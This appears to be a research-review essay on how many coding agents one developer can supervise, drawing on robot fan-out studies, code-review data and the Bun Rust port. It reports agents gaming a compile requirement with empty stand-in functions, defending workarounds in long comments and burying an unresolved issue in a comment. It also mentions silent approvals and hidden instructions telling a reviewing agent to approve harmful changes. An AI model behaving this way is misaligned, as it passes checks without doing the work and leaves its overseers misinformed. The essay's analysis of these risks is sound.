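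However, this reply greatly weakens the case for calling developers managers, because it narrows management to scoping, briefing and reviewing, which senior engineers also do. One blogger who considers using agents fundamentally a management activity says it requires writing a good brief, breaking a problem down and reviewing critically, and adds that people often see these skills as the hallmarks of staff engineers.

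Two research papers disagree about whether to call developers managers, but they describe nearly the same job. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) calls the new role the "developer-manager", but treats architectural design, critique and review as its central skills. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* argues that engineers do not become "mere managers of AI agents", because they design and monitor the process by which agents produce software.

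Most of the dispute is therefore about words. Suppose an agent keeps editing a folder that the developer told it to leave alone. A manager who thinks like Huston would add an automated check, which a principal engineer would call a guardrail. A programmer would write a hook, and an operator would remove the agent's permission to edit the folder. All four would stop repeating the instruction and make the mistake impossible, or at least easy to notice.

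The choice of words matters when a company decides how to train, promote and hire people. If it takes "manager" literally, it may send engineers on courses about coaching and motivation, which have no obvious use with agents. Any of the other descriptions would lead it to focus on system design, precise specifications, testing and code review. The operator comparison is also a reason to set aside time for working without agents. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* warns of "hollow orchestrators", developers who approve work they can no longer judge. People who think of themselves purely as managers may be slow to notice that they are losing that ability.

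Companies already have a promotion ladder for senior engineers who manage nobody, and it rewards technical judgement. Using it for people who direct agents avoids the temptation to treat the number of agents as headcount. It may also make agents easier to introduce. AI Engineer (2026), which runs conferences for people who build with AI, warns in a talk on adopting agents across teams that calling the developer a "conductor" creates friction over identity, and advises giving skeptical engineers a technical path.

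The descriptions differ most in their implications for hiring. A company that sees developers as managers will favor applicants who have led people, as Kilo does, while one that prefers an alternative description will favor those with the deepest technical knowledge. Choosing between the descriptions therefore means predicting which applicants will get better software out of their agents.

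## The case that one person can supervise only a few agents

The case for a small span of control is that agents work in parallel, while the person supervising them can do only one thing at a time. A developer can start ten coding agents in ten minutes, but she alone has to brief them, answer their questions, judge their results and decide what to merge, and she can't read ten finished changes at once. Beyond some number, an extra agent only adds to the work waiting for her.

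Osmani (2026), in *Your parallel Agent limit*, argues that one person can supervise only a few agents, even though he also thinks that agents need a manager. He writes that agents do the generating, while evaluating, deciding and integrating stay "single-threaded", a programmer's term for work done one step at a time. This explains why there is a limit but not how many agents one person can supervise. The best starting point for estimating that number is research on people who control several robots.

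### Fan-out

In the early 2000s, researchers at Brigham Young University wanted to know how many robots one person could keep working. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich say a robot's neglect time ends when its performance drops below the lowest level the person will accept, for instance when it hits an obstacle.

A robot that runs for 40 minutes and then needs 20 minutes of attention takes up a third of her time, so she has room for three. In general, each robot's share of her time is the interaction time divided by the whole cycle, and fan-out is one divided by that share:

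fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, reach the same result by counting. If one robot's neglect time is long enough for three interactions, the person can attend to three other robots before the first needs her again, so she can supervise four in total. They treat this as an upper bound, and it assumes that the robots are identical and that none depends on another's work.

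When the robots differ, each one's neglect time has to be long enough for the person to attend to all the others. A developer with a mixed set of tasks has the same problem. If one agent asks a question every 10 minutes and another has just finished a change that takes 15 minutes to review, the first will be idle before she finishes the review.

The number of agents a person can supervise also depends on their standards, because a higher performance threshold shortens the neglect time. A developer who wants to catch a wrong approach early has to check on the agent during the run, so she can direct fewer agents than a colleague who is willing to discard a bad result at the end.

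### A 40-minute run

For a coding agent, neglect time is roughly the length of an uninterrupted run, and interaction time is mostly briefing and review. Suppose an agent works for 40 minutes on a task that takes 5 minutes to brief and 15 to review. Interaction time is 20 minutes, so fan-out is 40/20 + 1, or 3. The other rows change one or two of these numbers.

| Case | Run (min) | Briefing (min) | Review (min) | Fan-out |
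|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 40 | 5 | 15 | 3 |
| Longer run, same review | 90 | 5 | 15 | 5.5 |
| Longer run, review grows in proportion | 90 | 5 | 34 | 3.3 |
| Longer run, much longer brief | 90 | 30 | 15 | 3 |
| Faster agent, same review | 20 | 5 | 15 | 2 |

An agent that can work alone for 90 minutes nearly doubles the number of agents a developer can supervise, provided that she can still review the result in 15 minutes. But an agent that works more than twice as long will usually change more code. If review time grows in proportion to the run, to about 34 minutes, she can supervise little more than three agents, and the small gain comes from writing fewer briefs. If review always takes three eighths as long as the run, she can supervise fewer than 3.7 agents, however long each one works. Longer unattended runs therefore let her supervise substantially more agents only if review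 time grows more slowly than output.

The effort of writing instructions for an agent can also outweigh the benefit of having it work alone. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that runs by itself for a long time but takes its orders in formal logic, which could be so hard to write that the person ends up worse off. A coding task that needs half an hour of specification is a milder case.

Fan-out measures how many agents are busy, not how much work gets finished. In the starting case, the developer completes three tasks an hour because each one needs 20 minutes of her time. She can keep 5.5 agents busy with 90-minute runs and the same review time, but only two with the faster agent, and in both cases she still completes three tasks an hour. The longer runs help her only if those tasks are bigger. Someone who runs five agents while a colleague runs two may have slower agents. Olsen and Goodrich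 similarly warn that slowing a robot down lengthens its neglect time, because it takes longer to reach the next obstacle.

### Robots in a maze

Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out* (2004), tested the idea with simulated robots. Groups of eight people raced to find ten targets in a maze, using 18 robots each. The fastest won prizes; earlier participants, who were paid whether they tried or not, often hadn't tried. Olsen and Wood measured fan-out as the average number of robots active at one time.

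The three types of robot had identical controls. Simple robots stopped at the first obstacle, bouncing robots tried to get past it, and planning robots planned a route around obstacles within sensor range.

| Robot | Dense maze | Sparser maze | Dense maze, low-resolution screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1.46 | 1.84 | 1.12 |
| Bouncing | 2.94 | 3.36 | 2.47 |
| Planning | 5.11 | 9.09 | 3.97 |

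These results count against the idea that human attention has a fixed capacity of three or four. People using the same controls kept between one and nine robots going, depending on the robot and the maze. Fan-out with the best robots fell by about a fifth on the low-resolution screen, where the maze no longer fitted and people had to scroll. Tripling the speed of the simple robots cut fan-out from 2.54 to 0.89, so people couldn't keep even one of them moving all the time.

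The researchers first tried to measure neglect time by letting robots run alone until they stopped, but the resulting times were much too long. Real users stepped in earlier, either because they saw a dead end coming or because they didn't trust the robot to sort out a small problem. A developer who reads an agent's log while it works is doing the same thing, so part of her 40 minutes of neglect time is really interaction time.

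Olsen and Wood think interaction time has at least four parts: checking which robot needs attention, recalling what it was doing, working out what it should do next, and giving the command. The first two take longer as the person adds robots. A developer who times herself with a single agent and puts the result into the formula will therefore somewhat overestimate how many agents she can supervise.

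### Waiting for the operator

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, argue that the basic formula leaves out waiting. A drone in trouble may have to queue while its operator deals with another one. It may also wait because she hasn't noticed that anything is wrong. They add both kinds of delay to the interaction time:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

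In one experiment, 12 people, most of them with some piloting experience, each supervised four simulated drones attacking air defenses. Each person did two half-hour sessions, one with 7 events that called for a change of plan and one with 13. Once operators turned to a drone in trouble, they took an average of 81.5 seconds to send it a solution. Drones that had to queue for attention waited an average of 35.0 seconds. When the operator hadn't noticed the problem, the average wait was 263.7 seconds.

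For the busier sessions, the corrected formula gave a capacity 36% to 67% lower than the original formula did, depending on which planning software the operator used. The drop was 36% with the most automated version, which armed and fired by itself unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds. Operators still overlooked problems even though automation had removed much of their work.

The exact percentages deserve little weight because only three people used each version of the software. Everyone also supervised four drones, so the lower capacities come from a formula applied to the measured delays, and nobody tested performance with two drones or eight. The more useful finding is that unnoticed problems caused most of the waiting, 63% in the quieter sessions and 72% in the busier ones.

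If finished runs in the 40-minute example wait an average of 10 minutes before the developer turns to them, fan-out falls from 3 to 2.3. But a waiting coding agent usually does no harm, unlike a drone, which some operators let fly into a threat area. A developer who doesn't mind idle agents can therefore run more than the formula gives. An agent that has misunderstood its instructions is more like the drone, because it keeps going in the wrong direction until somebody notices.

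The formula also assumes that the developer does nothing else. With three agents in the starting case, briefing and review fill her whole hour. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. If the same holds for developers, she should run two agents rather than three.

Still, the arithmetic doesn't always give a small number. *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a paper on robot learning, estimates from trials with one robot that ten would take up between 8.5% and 30.8% of an operator's time, depending on the task. In the most demanding of its four tasks, the robot ran for about 23 minutes and needed 42 seconds of help. The paper acknowledges that these averages don't show how often several robots would need help at once. Even so, they show that the case for supervising only a few coding agents depends on how long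 it takes to review code, and would fail if reviews took 42 seconds.

### Review after output doubled

If review is the bottleneck, reviewers should fall behind when a company's output rises quickly. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

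By the end, the average active developer was opening 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, and about 90% of all pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work. The total number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold, partly because more people were contributing. The number of reviewers had grown only 1.5-fold, so each had about twice as many pull requests to handle. The median pull request had also grown, from 35 changed lines to 61.

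Careful human review did not keep up with the number of pull requests. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person other than the author fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that got an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before.

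Those last two figures are the study's best evidence that human capacity for review is fixed. Reviewers had twice the work but gave no more written feedback. However, they may have read some of the changes carefully before approving them without comment, and reviewers have less to write when an automated tool has already pointed out the problems.

The study doesn't record how many agents each developer ran. It also covers only reviews by colleagues, so it leaves out the time developers spent reading their own agents' work before asking for a review.

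The quality figures complicate the argument further. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change didn't rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take these figures only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, and they point out that such measures miss many defects, outages and maintenance problems. Someone who believes one person can supervise many agents could go further and say that the company had been doing more human review than it needed.

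Human review has also declined in open-source projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analyzed public AI projects from 224 organizations and found that AI-written pull requests were less likely than others to get a human review, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. Among contributors classed as "fleet operators", the share of pull requests that got a human review fell below 30%. That share was already only about 50% in early 2024, before the study could detect any AI-written pull requests, so agents can't explain the whole difference between this group and other contributors.

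AI review may not relieve reviewers as much as they hope. In the survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers said that AI review helped with speed and quality, but those who had adopted it did not report less difficulty in keeping up. Teams that were already struggling may have been quicker to adopt it, which would hide a benefit.

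### How many sessions people actually run

Jellyfish, which sells software for measuring engineering work, used 30 days of Claude Code activity data to count how many sessions each user had active at the same time. Jellyfish Research's *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency* reports that 84% of users peaked at one or two sessions, 11.4% at three, and only 4.7% at four or more.

Peak counts also overstate how many agents people usually run at once. More than one agent was running during 6.1% of all active time. Even users who had at some point run four or more sessions at once spent over 80% of their active time with one session and 3.9% with four or more.

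Jellyfish Research suspects an "attention barrier" at about two agents, though it also mentions budgets, infrastructure and the time it takes to learn new tools. The data can't separate these explanations. They show what people did, which may be well below what they could have done. Among the 84% who never ran more than one session, the median user was active for only 0.7 hours in the month and committed no code. Many of them had therefore barely used the tool and can't have run into the limits of their attention.

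Heavy users are more informative. The median user with a peak of four or more simultaneous sessions was active for 32.5 hours and made 69.5 commits (saved sets of changes). If these users still spend most of their time with one agent, running many sessions at once was probably rare among Claude Code users in that month. But the data leave out subagents and all other companies' tools, so a developer with one Claude Code session and three Codex sessions would count as running one agent.

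### Three tools are not three agents

The most widely repeated number in this debate is three, which comes from a survey that counted AI tools, not agents. *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026) reports on the survey, which the consulting firm BCG conducted in January 2026 among 1,488 full-time workers in the United States. Respondents rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that AI tools had increased their overall productivity. The average was 3.3 for people using one tool, 3.8 for two, 4.1 for three and 3.7 for four or more, according to Isarta's *Brain Fry*, which describes the chart of these ratings.

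The number of AI tools a person uses doesn't show how many agents they supervise. A developer who runs ten sessions in Claude Code is using one tool, while a marketing manager who has a chatbot, a translator, an image generator and a meeting transcriber open is using four and may not be supervising any agents. The respondents also worked in all kinds of jobs and reported their own impression of their productivity. The chart compares separate groups, so people who use four tools may differ from people who use three in many other ways.

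Even taken at face value, the drop is modest. People with four or more tools rated their gains higher than people with one, and almost as high as people with two. Rogelberg (2026) nevertheless wrote in the Fortune article *'AI brain fry' is real* that productivity "plummeted".

Other accounts of the survey replace "tools" with "agents". The website AI Productivity reports the result correctly but then calls it a "hard ceiling" on how many agents a person can supervise. The newsletter article *AI Brain Fry*, from The Work Forward, uses the result to argue that engineers who run 5 or 10 agents are probably producing poor work. That may be true, but the survey can't show it.

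Big Medium, a design studio's site, quotes the survey's researchers as saying that people whose AI work needed a lot of direct monitoring reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. About one in seven AI users had experienced what the researchers call "brain fry", a mental fog after intensive use or supervision of AI. According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026), those most at risk used several tools or oversaw several agents.

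This supports the claim that supervising agents is tiring, but doesn't show how many agents are too many. The researchers want companies to set limits for overseeing agents, similar to their norms for how many people a manager supervises. The Decoder's *Study warns of "AI Brain Fry" as workers hit cognitive limits* points out that all the data are self-reported and that BCG advises companies on adopting AI.

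### Developers who report a small number

Osmani says his own limit is three or four agents in a typical session. He says much of the strain comes from "background vigilance", the worry that an agent he hasn't checked for 20 minutes may be going wrong. He also has to remember how much he trusts each agent, and when he loses track, he rereads everything that agent has produced. He cites Simon Willison's remark that running four agents in parallel wears a person out by 11 in the morning.

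His working habits fit the fan-out formula quite well. For a two-hour session with three agents, he chooses tasks whose results he can review in 30 minutes each. The 90 minutes of review leave half an hour for briefing and questions. With a fourth agent, review would take the full two hours. But he doesn't consider his limit fixed. Two agents working on new architectural problems tire him faster than four doing well-defined migrations, and he recommends narrowing each agent's task before reducing the number of agents.

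Superset's *managing coding agents in parallel* reports a higher number. The company, which makes software for this purpose, says its staff each reliably manage five to seven agents, but most of these agents spend more time waiting for review than working. By Olsen and Wood's measure, which counts only active robots, the fan-out is probably closer to three. Osmani and Superset may therefore differ mostly in how much idle time they accept.

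Superset wants to reach 100 agents per person by the end of 2026. With 40-minute runs, the formula would allow about 24 seconds per run for briefing and review together. The company seems to accept this, since it wants reviews to take seconds. It proposes that agents and automated tests check the work first. The agent would then prepare a summary, start the application and open the page that needs attention. If such help cut review in the 40-minute example from 15 minutes to 5, fan-out would rise from 3 to 5, which is a useful improvement but still far below 100.

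### Better tools and clearer displays

The strongest testimony against a fixed small number comes from Rémy Duthu, an engineer at Mergify, which sells tools for merging code. In March 2026 he limited himself to two agents and defended the limit by comparing it to a manager's span of control. By June he sometimes had a dozen sessions open and felt less harried. *How Agents Work With Parallel Agents* (Duthu, 2026) gives two reasons. Agents had become able to carry a task from a clear goal to finished code, so they interrupted him less, and Claude Code's session list now showed him which agents needed attention.

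He had previously treated watching for agents that needed him and finding old sessions as a single burden. When a reviewer asked for changes, perhaps days later, he had to find the right session among forty terminal tabs. Naming sessions and pinning the important ones solved much of the problem of finding them. He is still limited by how many agents need him within the same five minutes, which he says is almost never more than two.

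Some of his dozen agents are only waiting for a reviewer, though, because he keeps each session pinned until its change is merged and deployed. Many of the tasks are small chores from a backlog, about thirty in three weeks, or two per working day. He has improved the agents but also given them easier work, which in Olsen and Wood's terms is an easier maze.

The older experiments support his view that displays matter, but they also show that a display can distract operators. One version of Cummings and Mitchell's software highlighted upcoming busy periods and recommended schedule changes. Operators became absorbed in improving the schedule and lost track of their drones, which then waited longer. A good status display mainly removes waiting and searching. In the 40-minute example with 10-minute waits, a perfect display would bring fan-out from 2.3 back up to 3. Increasing fan-out further would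 require longer runs or shorter reviews.

Duthu admits that code review has become harder for his teammates, who now get more pull requests from him. In the 40-minute example, a developer who left all the reviewing to a colleague would spend only 5 minutes on each run and could keep nine agents busy, but each run would still take 20 minutes of somebody's time. If her colleagues did the same, they would send her their agents' changes, and she would soon spend her day reviewing again.

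## The case that one person can supervise dozens of agents

People who say that one person can supervise dozens of agents mostly accept that reading code is slow, but they deny that the supervisor has to read all of it. If she plans the work carefully, automated tests catch many of the faults, and other agents review the changes, most runs can start and finish without taking up her time. She deals only with the runs that go wrong, which managers call management by exception. Economists have a simple model of how much one person can supervise this way.

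### Fifty agents or eight

Garicano (2000), in *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production*, argues that a firm should divide knowledge so that production workers learn to solve the common or easy problems and pass the rarer, harder ones to specialists. This keeps the specialists, whose knowledge is expensive, free of routine work.

Xu, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy*, use a simplified version with one layer of workers and one of experts. Each worker takes on one problem per unit of time, and each question costs an expert a fixed amount of time. The number of workers one expert can serve is then

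span = 1 / (share of tasks escalated × time per escalation)

where the time per escalation is a fraction of the time a worker spends on a task.

Suppose the workers are agents that escalate 10% of their tasks. If each escalation takes the person a fifth of the time an agent spends on a task, each agent uses 2% of her time, and she can supervise 50. If tasks take 40 minutes, she spends eight minutes on one task in ten and none on the other nine.

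Suppose agents also make silent errors, so she checks every result, and each check takes a tenth of the task time, or four minutes. Each agent then takes 12% of her time, and her span falls to about 8 agents. The table adds two more cases.

| Tasks the agents escalate | Results she checks | Her time per agent | Span |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | 2% | 50 |
| 10% | All | 12% | 8.3 |
| None | All | 10% | 10 |
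| 10% | One in ten | 3% | 33 |

If the developer checks every result, checking limits how many agents she can supervise far more than answering their questions does. Agents that never asked for help would raise the number only from about 8 to 10. Checking one result in ten brings it back up to 33, but then she misses most silent errors. Thirty-three agents on 40-minute tasks finish about 400 tasks in an eight-hour day. If 5% of those tasks contain a silent error, she would catch about 2 of the 20 errors.

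One person can therefore supervise 50 agents only if the agents ask for help when they need it, or if some check catches the errors they miss and takes less time than she would need to read their work.

Xu and colleagues doubt that generative AI can detect when it needs help. They argue that its errors look like correct work to anyone without expertise in the subject, and that one error can cost far more than the task is worth. They therefore assume that people check every output, and they call the time this takes a "validation tax". In their model, when AI takes over junior workers' tasks, the number of juniors per expert falls and then rises as the AI becomes more capable. At first the firm needs fewer juniors, while the experts get as many questions as before. Later it hires juniors who know more and ask fewer questions.

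That result is about juniors per expert, so it is weak evidence about agents per person. The assumption behind it is more relevant here, because people who run dozens of agents reject it. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) offers a model more favorable to them, in which autonomous AI agents act both as workers and as the specialists who help those workers, and the most knowledgeable people gain the most. That fits the idea of one expert with a large staff of agents. But Xu and colleagues point out that such models leave out the work of validating what the agents produce.

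### Seventy people for 3,000 cars

Robotaxis are the best-known example of machines that request human help when they need it. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 driverless vehicles, or one assistant for about 43 vehicles. The assistants respond to requests from the cars rather than watching them continuously, and a car's software can use or reject their advice.

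The requests can't take up much time. Seventy people on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, and Waymo provides more than 400,000 rides a week, so the assistants average less than two minutes per ride, including time spent waiting for requests. How often the cars request help is unknown. Senator Ed Markey sent written questions to seven companies, including Waymo, and said that none disclosed how often its assistants step in, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). The ratio of 43 also counts every vehicle in the fleet, though some are presumably parked or charging at any moment.

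Waymo shows that one person can manage dozens of machines by exception when the machines are good enough at detecting when they need help. But a robotaxi's job is done when the passenger gets out, and if the car drove badly, the passenger or other drivers probably noticed. A coding agent leaves a change that other people will build on, and a fault in it may not show for months. Waymo's assistants don't have to do anything like code review, which limited the developer in the 40-minute example to three agents.

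### Adding a layer

Garicano's formula also leaves out briefing agents, which alone would limit the developer in the 40-minute example to nine agents. To direct dozens, she has to write one brief that covers many tasks and have something else divide it into those tasks.

Layered supervision lets a developer supervise many agents while directing only a few. Suppose she directs 5 orchestrators, each with 10 subagents. The orchestrators answer the 50 subagents' questions and check their results, so she handles only the problems they can't settle. If the subagents escalate 10% of their tasks and the orchestrators settle nine in ten of those, 1% of tasks reach her. If each of those takes her a fifth of the time a subagent spends on a task, she could in theory supervise 500 subagents.

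In the 1960s, the economist Oliver Williamson argued that such layers limit how large firms can grow. Each level of a hierarchy passes on slightly altered instructions, so part of what the people at the bottom do no longer serves the aims of the people at the top, which he called loss of control. If 90% of the intent survives each handover, 81% survives two and 73% survives three. The developer's brief passes through two handovers to reach the 50 subagents, and another layer of orchestrators would add a third.

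Williamson's arithmetic doesn't by itself rule out large hierarchies. Five hundred agents with 73% of their work on target do far more useful work than 50 agents with 81%. But this comparison treats the remaining 27% as harmless waste. In a software project, off-target code stays in the product until somebody finds and removes it, and it can break the code around it.

A developer can also have every subagent read the same instructions word for word, whereas the chief executive of a large company can't brief every employee in person. The instructions therefore don't change as they pass from one level to the next, although an agent can still misread them. The largest well-documented case of one engineer directing many agents clearly shows both the advantage and the remaining problem.

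### One engineer and a million lines

Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript outside a web browser. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. In May 2026, he had Claude agents translate all of Bun from the programming language Zig into Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had been causing crashes. Sumner describes how he did it in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026).

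He first spent about three hours working out with Claude how each pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust, and Claude wrote the answers into a guide. Agents then produced a table of how long each piece of data has to stay in memory. Other agents reviewed the guide and the table, and he read both himself. He tried the procedure on 3 files before starting it on all 1,448.

In each round, one agent wrote the code, two others reviewed it, and a fourth applied their corrections. The reviewers saw only the changes, without the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. At the peak, four workflows of 16 agents each ran at once, for a total of 64 agents. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, writing the Rust code to replace 535,496 lines of Zig took about two days.

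None of the new code worked yet. The compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which the workflow divided among the 64 agents. The agents then worked through Bun's failing tests. Sumner merged the result, which added slightly over a million lines, on May 14, eleven days after he started.

For most of those days he read the agents' output, looking for problems. When he found one, he usually changed the workflow rather than the code. Early on, agents sharing a folder used commands that removed each other's unfinished work, so he banned those commands. Later he asked for every part of the program to compile, and agents took this to mean they could replace functions that didn't compile with empty stand-ins. They also wrote long comments defending their workarounds. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

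The empty stand-ins are a good example of Williamson's problem. All the agents had the same instruction, and empty functions do compile, but they weren't what Sumner wanted. He caught them because he was reading the output.

Sumner started about 50 workflows in total, with at most 4 going at once and about 64 agents running at the peak. Only the peak number of agents supports the claim that one person can supervise dozens. Osmani manages about four, and someone who believes in small spans could argue that Sumner's span was also 4, counting the workflows he ran at once rather than the agents within them.

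Sumner also can't have read everything, because a million lines in 11 days comes to about 95 lines a minute for 16 hours a day. Instead, he mostly supervised the checking. He says he checked whether the reviewing agents were catching discrepancies and enforcing the two guides, and that he read a lot of the code next to the original. He also made sure the tests were really running and tried out a number of commands himself.

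### Why the port was easy to check

The old version of Bun was an exact specification for the new one. Sumner wanted the same behavior, and a translation so literal that each new file resembled its old counterpart. Nobody had to decide what Bun should do, and a reviewer who doubted a line could look up the original.

Bun's developers had also written their tests in TypeScript rather than the language Bun itself was written in, so the same tests worked for both versions. On one of the systems they tested, the tests made nearly 1.4 million checks. The tests existed before the agents wrote any code, so they couldn't reflect the agents' misunderstandings, and Sumner reports that nobody skipped or deleted any. The Rust compiler also checked the code without anyone having to do it by hand.

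A developer who asks agents for a new billing feature has none of these checks, except perhaps the compiler. There is no old version to compare with, and somebody has to write new tests. If agents write both the code and the tests from the same brief, the same misunderstanding can affect both, and the tests will pass.

Even under such favorable conditions, 19 known regressions (faults in things that used to work) got through, all of which the team has since fixed. Most came from lines that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. In one case, Zig ran a step in every version of the program, while the nearly identical Rust line left it out of the version that users get. Reviewers who check whether two files look alike are unlikely to notice such a difference.

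Another regression cut the number of long file names Bun can store from 8.4 million to 270,272, which some real projects exceeded. An agent had put in a temporary value, with a comment that a later phase would supply the right one, and nobody changed it. The agent raised the issue only in the comment, so the person who could have resolved it never heard about it.

Nineteen regressions is a small number for a million lines, though the count includes only those that somebody found. Sumner's employer also sells the model he used. Actual use provides some evidence, as Claude Code has run on the Rust version since June and Willison found traces of that version in his own copy. The port cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year.

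### Fifty agents at Kiro

Doerrfeld (2026), in *One engineer, 50 agents*, reports a similar number for ordinary product development. Kathy Kam, who leads engineering for Kiro, Amazon Web Services' agentic coding product, says that an engineer on her team might have as many as 50 agents running at once. Some of these agents write code while others plan, review or fix, so the figure doesn't mean 50 separate pieces of work. It also doesn't show how many agents the engineer briefs personally.

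Agents do at least some of the checking. Kam says her engineers are also responsible for making sure the agents' output is right, but we can't tell from the number of agents how much of the code the engineers read. Other material from AWS suggests that people still read a good deal. Kiro's *Frontier engineering teams don’t just adopt AI tools* describes teams that let agents run overnight and review the generated code in the morning. The number of agents such a team can run overnight is limited by how much code it can read the next day. In a talk published by AI Engineer, Clare Liguori, an AWS engineer who works mostly on Kiro, says that parallel agents increase the demands on reviewers, especially less experienced ones.

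Kam's methods fit Garicano's model closely. Her engineers divide the work in advance so that agents don't get in each other's way. She also wants each agent to run with as little interruption as possible, which means a low escalation rate in the formula. Liguori recommends giving agents simple stand-ins for outside services so they can test their work and fix mistakes before returning it.

Kam also applies more scrutiny where a mistake would do more harm. Amazon calls a decision that is easy to undo a two-way door, and one that is hard to undo a one-way door. Small add-on apps for Kiro are two-way doors, and she wants as many of them as possible. The way Kiro's memory works is a one-way door because customers come to rely on it, so her team thinks harder about it. This is a sensible answer to silent errors, since it accepts more of them where they do little harm. But someone who spends the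 week on the memory system will probably run far fewer than 50 agents.

Kam advises teams to track rollbacks, which undo released changes, and re-prompts, where an engineer has to ask an agent again. Both would be good tests of her own figure. If engineers with 50 agents roll back no larger a share of their changes than those with 5, then one person really can supervise 50. AWS sells Kiro, so it has as much reason as anyone to publish the comparison.

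Agents can take over much of the development work at a company outside the AI industry, but it can be hard to tell who checked that work. AAIF's *Code is cheap proof is the bottleneck* describes Grace, a software platform at A Place for Mom, which helps families find care for older people. Over ten months, its team opened 3,478 pull requests and merged 2,822 of them (81%), with the help of a ten-stage review by several agents. The other 656 may be faults that the agents caught, work that people rejected, or changes that were no longer needed. AAIF still concludes from cases like this that agents now write code faster than anyone can verify it.

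### When the reviewer is an agent too

Sumner and Kam both leave much of the reviewing to agents, but a reviewing agent may have the same weaknesses as the agent that wrote the code. Two reviewers that each miss 40% of faults will together miss 16% if their misses are independent, but still 40% if they miss the same faults.

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much one reviewing agent helps. Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 each drafted solutions to 116 programming-contest problems, and each model reviewed its own drafts and the other's. The reviewer read the problem and the draft without running anything, then returned the draft unchanged or corrected. Hidden tests then checked the result.

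| Writer | Reviewer | Correct drafts | Wrong drafts fixed | Correct drafts broken | Correct after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 83 | 26 of 33 | 5 | 104 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 83 | 21 of 33 | 6 | 98 |
| Claude | Claude | 106 | 3 of 10 | 3 | 106 |
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 106 | 3 of 10 | 13 | 96 |

GPT-5.5 repaired nearly two thirds of its own wrong drafts, so a model can find some of its own errors. But neither reviewer repaired more than 3 of Claude's 10 wrong drafts. A better writer leaves fewer errors, but those that remain are harder to fix, and a review helps least with them. Ten drafts are too few to tell whether a different model would generally repair more.

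The drafts that review broke matter at least as much to anyone who hopes to leave review to agents. GPT-5.5 turned 13 of Claude's correct programs into wrong ones, and the team did worse than it would have without the review, although the drop was only just statistically significant. On a real project, existing tests would catch some of these errors, so the experiment is best read as a measure of agents that review by reading alone.

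*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested model reviewers on 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of work by Claude (ten code modules, ten tutorials and ten presentation scripts). Two reviews by the same model in fresh sessions together found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of them with a review by a different model raised this to 56.7%. Two reviews by the same model also overlapped more in what they found (52.2%) than reviews by different models did (37% to 46%), as one would expect if different models tend to miss different errors.

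However, the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest of the outside models, so the gain may come more from using a better reviewer than from using a different one. The study is also small and has a single author, and even the mixed pair missed over 40% of the errors.

Sumner separates the writer from the reviewers because he thinks an agent is biased toward getting its own code accepted. But Song found that a model reviewing its own work scored 28.6% in a fresh session and 27.1% in the session that produced the work, a difference that could easily be chance. The score combined finding real errors and avoiding false ones. Some of the same-model records were unverified, and the two arrangements also differed in whether the reviewer saw the original request. Still, the tests probably contributed more to the Bun port than the separate sessions did.

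Using several different models may help less than it seems. Song cites 2025 research by Kim and colleagues on more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had more errors in common. If the same is true of code review, better models will miss fewer faults, but the faults they miss will overlap more.

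*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents can replace human reviewers, but concedes that a language model may silently approve a change when its assessment is uncertain, and may miss the kinds of security flaws it tends to write. Somebody could also hide instructions in a comment telling the reviewing agent to approve a harmful change. The paper proposes using several agents, ideally with different models, and requiring them all to agree before a change is merged.

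*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) is more critical of agreement. When models with similar training vote on an answer, the majority can settle on the same plausible mistake and discard the few correct answers. The two papers consider different procedures, since a rule that everyone must approve lets a single dissenter block a change, while a vote overrules the dissenter. But neither procedure catches a fault that every reviewer misses. *The Specification as Quality Gate* therefore prefers deterministic checks against a written specification. Bun's tests provided much the same kind of check.

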